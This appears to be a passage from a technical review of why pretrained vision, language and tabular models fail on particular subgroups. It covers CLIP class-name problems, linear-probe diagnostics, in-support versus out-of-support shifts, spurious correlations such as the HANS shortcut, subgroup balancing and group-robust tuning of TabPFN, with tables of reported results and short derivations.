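Extra names can also cause confusion. In the Living-17 task, Vicuna listed the gibbon, a small ape, as both an ape and a monkey. With class names alone, CLIP labelled 14% of gibbons correctly, against 93.5% of other apes. Vicuna also listed "rug" among the things found near a bed, in a task where "rug" was a separate label. CHiLS is especially sensitive to overlapping descriptions, because it calculates probabilities as though each picture fits only one of them. On the full ImageNet task, which involved about 11,000 names,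 its accuracy with CLIP fell to 0.1%. Moayeri and colleagues suspect rounding errors in products of very small probabilities, which would be fixable.

### Telling a bad name from missing features

When accuracy on a subclass is low, two tests help an engineer tell whether the class name or the image features are the cause.

The first test uses the subclass name as the label. If pictures of king penguins match "king penguin" better than any name from another class, the encoder recognises them and the label "bird" was the problem. The rival classes should get subclass names too, or the penguins have an unfair advantage. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses a similar step for models that answer questions about pictures. If a model answers wrongly, the test names the object and checks whether the model can then supply the fact.

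The second test is a linear probe, trained on labelled pictures that include the subclass. It bypasses the text encoder, so a good result shows that the image features contain the needed information. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot classifier was about as biased against Arctic foxes as a probe trained on CLIP's features with only 3% Arctic foxes among its fox pictures. Both classifiers use just one vector per class, so much of the problem seems to come from where the text encoder puts that vector.

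| Subclass name works | Linear probe works | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the broad class name | add subclass names |
| no | yes | the text encoder doesn't connect the name with the pictures | use a few labelled pictures |
| no | no | the image features | fine-tune, or pretrain on more relevant pictures |
| yes | no | the probe, probably from too few examples | label more pictures |

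The pattern in the second row can arise even when a model gets bigger. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on each of two datasets. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy fell once the text encoder passed a certain size, while linear-probe accuracy rose or levelled off. An engineer who looked only at zero-shot scores might have blamed the image features.

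A failed probe means little if it had only one or two pictures per class. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat the class name's vector $t$ as a noisy estimate of the average picture. With $n$ labelled pictures whose average is $\bar x$, the best estimate of the class's centre is

$$\hat m=\frac{n\bar x+\kappa t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

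where $\sigma^2$ is the spread of the pictures and $\tau^2$ is the error in the name's position. The name is therefore worth $\kappa$ labelled pictures, which they measured at 4 to 8 for models like CLIP. Over 11 datasets, a probe on DINOv3, which used no class names at all, scored 62.0% with one picture per class and 86.2% with sixteen.

Models that answer in text may show the reverse of CLIP's pattern. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that they handle broad categories reasonably well but become unreliable on closely related narrow ones. These models often fail to use information that their features contain. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed two of them, LLaVA and Qwen, for evidence of an object and its colour, material or shape. They estimate that this evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors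 and 70.0% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for imperfect probes.

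## Subgroup gaps caused by spurious correlation and imbalance

A classifier can also do badly on a subgroup that its labelled data did include. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of networks that were trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but relied on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. The networks therefore did poorly on untreated patients, who were rare in the data but most need a diagnosis.

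Researchers usually measure this kind of failure by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Two labels (collapsed lung or not) and one misleading cue (drain or no drain) give four groups, and average accuracy over all patients can be high even when accuracy on one group is very low.

Pretraining is less obviously helpful here than when a breed is missing. If the labelled data contain no dalmatians, pretraining can supply the missing information. The X-ray data already contain the information needed, but training on them rewards the network for relying on the drain.

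### What fine-tuning overwrites

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A shift is in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, even if its frequency has changed. It is out-of-support if some test inputs could not have come from that distribution, such as night-time photos after training on daytime ones. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with out-of-support shifts but does little for in-support ones.

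The argument starts from a linear classifier, and two numbers per picture are enough to show it. Suppose the task is to tell dogs ($y=1$) from cats ($y=-1$). The first number, $x_1$, is 1 outdoors, −1 indoors and 0 against a plain studio background. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the animal has a dalmatian's spots and 0 otherwise. The training data have equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 90% of the dogs outdoors, 90% of the cats indoors, no studio pictures and no spots. (A real picture also shows the animal, of course. Leaving that out keeps the arithmetic short.)

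Training minimises the logistic loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}.$$

This is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, all of which have $x_2=0$. Gradient descent therefore never changes $w_2$. From any starting point, it moves $w_1$ to $\ln 9\approx2.20$, where the classifier gives an outdoor picture a 90% chance of showing a dog.

A positive score means "dog". Suppose the pretrained model starts at $w=(0,2)$, so backgrounds don't affect its score and spots raise it. Suppose a model trained from scratch starts at $(0.3,-0.1)$. After training, their weights are $(2.20,\,2)$ and $(2.20,\,-0.1)$, respectively.

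| Test picture | Input | Score, pretrained start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dog indoors | (−1, 0) | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Dalmatian in a studio | (0, 1) | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| Dalmatian indoors | (−1, 1) | −0.20 | −2.30 |

Fine-tuning has removed the pretrained model's ability to ignore backgrounds, and both models now classify the plain dog as a cat. Only the pretrained model recognises the dalmatian in the studio, because the training data contained no information about spots. Indoors, the misleading background has slightly more influence than what the model learned in pretraining.

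The general theorem has the same form. If the training inputs span a subspace $W_{ref}$ and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

$$\hat w=w^*_{ref}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{ref}^{\perp}}\,w_{init}.$$

The first term depends only on the task data. The pretrained weights $w_{init}$ survive only in the directions at right angles to everything in those data. (Feature distortion rests on the same fact about gradients, but this model has no separate head that could go out of step with the untouched directions.)

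Deep networks are less constrained than this, because many different sets of weights can fit the same training images. The starting weights could therefore still matter on familiar kinds of input, and only experiments can show how much.

### Tinted and flipped pictures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. They fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained model, AugReg, on each altered training set, then compared the resulting models with the trend line for models of the same architecture trained from scratch.

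| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | half have their class's own colour tint, half a random tint | random tints | near zero |
| Class frequencies (in-support) | 500 of the classes make up 20% | the same classes make up 80% | near zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | no tint | random tints | substantial |
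| Flip (out-of-support) | upright | upside down | substantial |

The two tint experiments are the most informative comparison because their test pictures have the same random tints. Pretraining helped when the model had never trained on tinted pictures, but hardly helped when it had trained on misleading tints. On the in-support shifts, LP-FT, which trains the head first, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

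There are two exceptions. The pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training pictures had their class's own tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted pictures were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support. A CLIP model that started from its zero-shot weights also stayed robust under a misleading tint if fine-tuning barely changed it, though its accuracy was then lower on both tests.

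Ordinary benchmarks show the same contrast. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the largest of which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some were far above the trend line on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNet-V2, the re-collected test set, the best model had an effective robustness of 1.80 points.

To test whether pretraining did little on ImageNet-V2 because that set is in-support, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those of each shifted set. They counted a picture as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely to occur in ImageNet as in the shifted set. On sketches and renditions, pretraining gave much more effective robustness on the out-of-support part, even after they matched the two parts for difficulty. But the in-support part was tiny, with only 162 of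 about 51,000 sketches. On ImageNet-V2, 8,080 of 10,000 pictures counted as out-of-support, and pretraining still did almost nothing for them. The researchers think ImageNet-V2 is harder than ImageNet but involves little extrapolation. That may well be right, but it means that pretraining doesn't always help on pictures this test counts as out-of-support.

### Sixty-four pictures against all of CelebA

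If pretraining supplies what the labelled data lack, a small labelled set might be enough, as long as it isn't misleading. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task is to say whether a person is blond. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can do well by guessing from gender, but it will then fail on blond men.

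They built a replacement from pairs of images. Each pair has a real portrait and a copy in which an image editor has changed the hair colour, with masks protecting everything outside the hair. Gender, age and hairstyle therefore do not predict the label. All the portraits show women, to test whether variety is necessary.

A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA was barely above the trend line for models trained from scratch. The same model fine-tuned on 64 pictures from the new set had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the new set were also well above the line, but they needed many more pictures to reach a similar accuracy and generalized less well from women to men. So the curation removed the bias, and the pretraining reduced the number of pictures needed. A simpler set of 64 pictures of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less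 well.

On satellite pictures, the two kinds of help turned out to fix different errors. Pretraining with CLIP raised worst-region accuracy above the trend, and so did retraining only the last layer on data that gave every region equal weight. The pictures that each remedy put right overlapped little, and using both gave the greatest effective robustness. (Miller and colleagues had found no such benefit from ImageNet pretraining on an earlier version of this task, so the choice of pretrained model may matter here.)

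### Where unseen subclasses fit

Most subpopulation shifts are in-support, meaning that they change only the proportions of groups already in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list absent subpopulations as an exception and cite BREEDS, so pretraining ought to help a classifier recognize dalmatians even if its labeled training data had none. Pretraining did narrow the gap between seen and unseen subclasses in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

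The fit is uncertain in other ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test their rule on BREEDS, and they studied full fine-tuning, which seemed to leave Kumar and colleagues' models with little or no effective robustness. A breed missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning would also be out-of-support, but $w_{init}$ would then encode nothing specific to that breed.

The theory also has a limitation: it defines support by kinds of input, but the theorem is about directions, and a new kind of input may not involve a new direction. Suppose the training set in the example above also had spotted cats. A dalmatian would still be a new kind of animal, but spots would no longer be a new direction. Training would give spots a weight in favour of "cat", overwriting the knowledge from pretraining. New breeds are largely new combinations of coats, ears and legs already in the training data, so training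 can probably overwrite some of what the model learned about those breeds in pretraining.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Some evidence seems to go against the rule of thumb. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied a shortcut in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences in the training set, MNLI, share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first, so a model can learn to rely on shared words. The HANS test contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists."

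In a second task, a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The test for this task, PAWS, swaps words to change the meaning. BERT and RoBERTa are language models of the time and are small by current standards. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
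| BERT, base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all improved accuracy on HANS. Better MNLI scores probably don't fully explain the improvement, because ESIM, a model without pretraining, scored 78.1% on MNLI but was still at chance on HANS. Nothing helped much on PAWS.

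Tu and colleagues trace both results to counterexamples in the training data. Of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, 727 have a second sentence that uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. When the researchers removed the non-following pairs with the most shared words, accuracy on HANS dropped, and after enough removals most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause a similar drop. The question data contain only 247 counterexamples for PAWS, and that pattern is also harder to learn. Even when trained on about 12,000 PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90% accuracy, while they quickly reached 100% on HANS with the same number of HANS-style examples.

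The rare pairs also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Training that stops when ordinary validation accuracy levels off will therefore stop too early for the minority examples.

In vision, larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in some tasks but not others. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned networks of many sizes without correcting for imbalance. On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, worst-group performance improved steadily with the size of the pretrained network, and going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error by about 18%. On two CelebA tasks, size made no clear difference. In language, larger BERT models did better on the worst group of MNLI. Networks trained from scratch got neither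 better nor worse with size on any of the datasets.

### Can both be right?

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining doesn't enable extrapolation to unseen patterns, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is the one thing it helps with. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as unseen.

A handful of counterexamples to a pattern is technically in-support, but a model has little chance to learn from them without help. The 727 pairs are less than 0.2% of MNLI. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see this as the same effect they found with their strongest tint, where pretrained models learned more from a few unusual examples but kept the bias. It would also fit the results on model size, which helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. The smallest group has 56 training pictures in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA, according to Zhang and Ré's *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation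 Model Group Robustness* (2022). Two datasets are too few to confirm this, and they differ in many other ways.

This doesn't explain what happened after Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples. HANS was then out-of-support, so pretraining should have helped, but it didn't. The distinction between kinds of input and directions could explain why. Shared words and sentence structure both vary in MNLI, so HANS would contain new combinations of them but no new directions. The remaining MNLI data could therefore still determine how much weight the model gives each, and they favored relying on shared words.

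The studies also use different measures. Tu et al. and Pham et al. report plain accuracy or error, while Cohen-Wang et al. report accuracy above a trend line. A better model can improve on its worst group by moving along that line without rising above it. A good test would gradually increase the number of counterexamples from zero and compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch at equal in-distribution accuracy.

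### CLIP's worst groups

Zero-shot CLIP avoids the biases of the task's data but not those of the web data it was trained on. Zhang and Ré measured its worst-group accuracy. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The groups in Living-17 are subclasses, which all appear in the training data in similar numbers.

| Test | CLIP encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive adapter |
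|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% / 92.2% | 7.9% / 93.5% | 83.7% / 89.4% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% / 87.3% | 65.9% / 97.6% | 86.9% / 96.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% / 81.9% | 11.9% / 94.7% | 90.0% / 90.7% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% / 71.9% | 28.3% / 94.7% | 84.6% / 90.4% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% / 86.7% | 53.3% / 90.8% | 62.0% / 90.9% |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% / 86.6% | 84.0% / 98.6% | 80.0% / 97.5% |

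The overwriting is clear on CelebA, where a linear probe on the smaller encoder raised average accuracy by 13 points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 74% to 12%. On Living-17, where the training data are balanced, linear probing improved both measures.

A larger CLIP was no better at zero-shot classification of the worst group. Across five CLIP encoders, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 25.7% to 47.0%, and ViT-L/14, the largest, had the lowest score. But with a linear probe, ViT-L/14 scored 58 points higher than ResNet-50. Its features evidently contained more of the information needed for the task, but zero-shot classification with class names didn't make use of it.

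The contrastive adapter is a small network on top of CLIP's fixed features. It moves the features of a picture that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong towards those of pictures of the same class that CLIP gets right, and away from those of similar pictures in other classes. Training doesn't need group labels, although Zhang and Ré did use group labels in the validation data to choose settings. The adapter raised worst-group accuracy by at least 16 points in every row, so most of these failures don't come from missing features. On balanced Living-17, an adapter trained in the ordinary way did even better.

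The exact scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) also tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds and got 88.3% for water birds on water and 70.1% for water birds on land, its worst group. That is far above any of Zhang and Ré's zero-shot scores, though both studies found that the background affects accuracy. The wording of the class names may partly explain the gap between the studies, since Zhang and Ré gained 19 points with ResNet-50 by naming the background in the prompt.

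### Polar bears on grass

The images in Waterbirds are artificial collages, whereas CounterAnimal (2024) uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), half of CounterAnimal shows animals in their usual surroundings and the other half shows them against unusual backgrounds, such as grass for polar bears.

CLIP models are less accurate on the unusual half of the data. In a re-analysis, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found a gap of more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study. The gap was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. This is encouraging for scale, but the two models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

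It is also doubtful that the background causes much of the gap. For these two models, the gap hardly changed when the researchers applied a method meant to isolate the animal from its surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which masks groups of pixels to see which ones CLIP's answer depends on, attributes the drop mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the frame and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may also be further away or half hidden. These look more like problems of unfamiliar appearance than of spurious correlation, and would need a different remedy.

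*From What to How* (2025) gives more direct evidence that size helps. It searched CLIP's internal components for ones that contributed unexpectedly strongly to a class, and found over 220 failures. Some came from misleading visual cues, and others from ambiguous names like "crane" or from text in the picture. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at scoring true members of a class above pictures that only shared the misleading cue. This is compatible with the Waterbirds result, because a model can rank pictures better and still misplace the boundary between two labels.

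### When balancing the data helps

The usual remedy for an outnumbered group is to give it more weight, but results vary. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved subgroup robustness under only some types of shift.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a trained model on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Some of the images were medical. For detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same with or without older patients in the fine-tuning data. For skin lesions, accuracy on pictures from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data left out that source.

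A subgroup's small share of the initial training data did not reliably predict whether adding examples of it would help. Patients with support devices accounted for less than a fifth of the chest X-rays in the first round of training, but adding more X-rays of such patients brought no improvement. Worse initial performance on a subgroup and an uneven mix of labels within it were not consistent predictors either.

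Their own explanation is that balance matters when the model's features keep the subgroups apart. Let $Z$ be the features, $y$ the label and $A$ the subgroup, and suppose that for each label

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(Z\mid y,A=1),\,P(Z\mid y,A=0)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. One such event is that the final layer answers correctly, so for a given label, the accuracy of any final layer on these features differs between the two subgroups by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gap is at most 5 points, whatever the fine-tuning data contained. Alloula and colleagues also found empirically that sensitivity to balance rose with the distance between subgroups, though they call the evidence for a causal link preliminary. Zhang and Ré had earlier found that CLIP's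 worst-group accuracy was higher when groups of the same class had similar features.

Under this bound, a head trained on poodles but not dalmatians will do nearly as well on dalmatians if the two breeds are nearly indistinguishable in the features. CLIP is unlikely to meet this condition, because training on captions that name breeds separates them in its features. The bound is then useless, and accuracy on the missing breed depends on how the features arrange the breeds, as in the example of Brittanys and bulldogs.

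The medical results don't apply directly to medical foundation models. The starting model had trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so it had already learned from every subgroup, including those with a 0% share in fine-tuning.

### Foundation models for tables

Pretraining is also used for tabular data, such as loan or customer records. TabPFN, which was pretrained on synthetic tables, takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the label of a new row without training on that table. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested it and competing methods on five datasets where some groups are scarce but present. The table gives averages over the five datasets. XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

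| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% |
| GEORGE, a group-robust method | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3, group-robust tuning | 79.3% | 72.6% |

TabPFN scored only 2 points higher than XGBoost on the worst group, and the newer version added about 1 more. The rule of thumb predicts a small gain like this for an in-support shift, although the two models differ in more than pretraining. GEORGE, which looks for hidden groups and trains for the worst of them, did far better than any foundation model unaided.

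The way TabPFN makes predictions shows how a minority loses out. It gives each context row $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i$, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that have it:

$$P(\text{label}=c\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\alpha_i(x).$$

In a simulation where two groups each made up 45% of the data and two each made up 5%, a typical test row from a majority group had 97% of its weight on rows from its own group. For a minority-group row, that share was only 23%, so its predicted label depended largely on rows from other groups.

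Kim and colleagues cluster the rows within each label to guess the groups, then retrain a small component that rescales the attention to improve performance on the worst guessed group. This changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. In the simulation, the typical minority row's attention weight on its own group rose to 56%. The same method improved four other tabular foundation models by 15 to 22 points on the worst group.

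The gains were smaller on census income data, averaging about 4 points for predictions within a state. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, the retuning lowered it to 70.9%.
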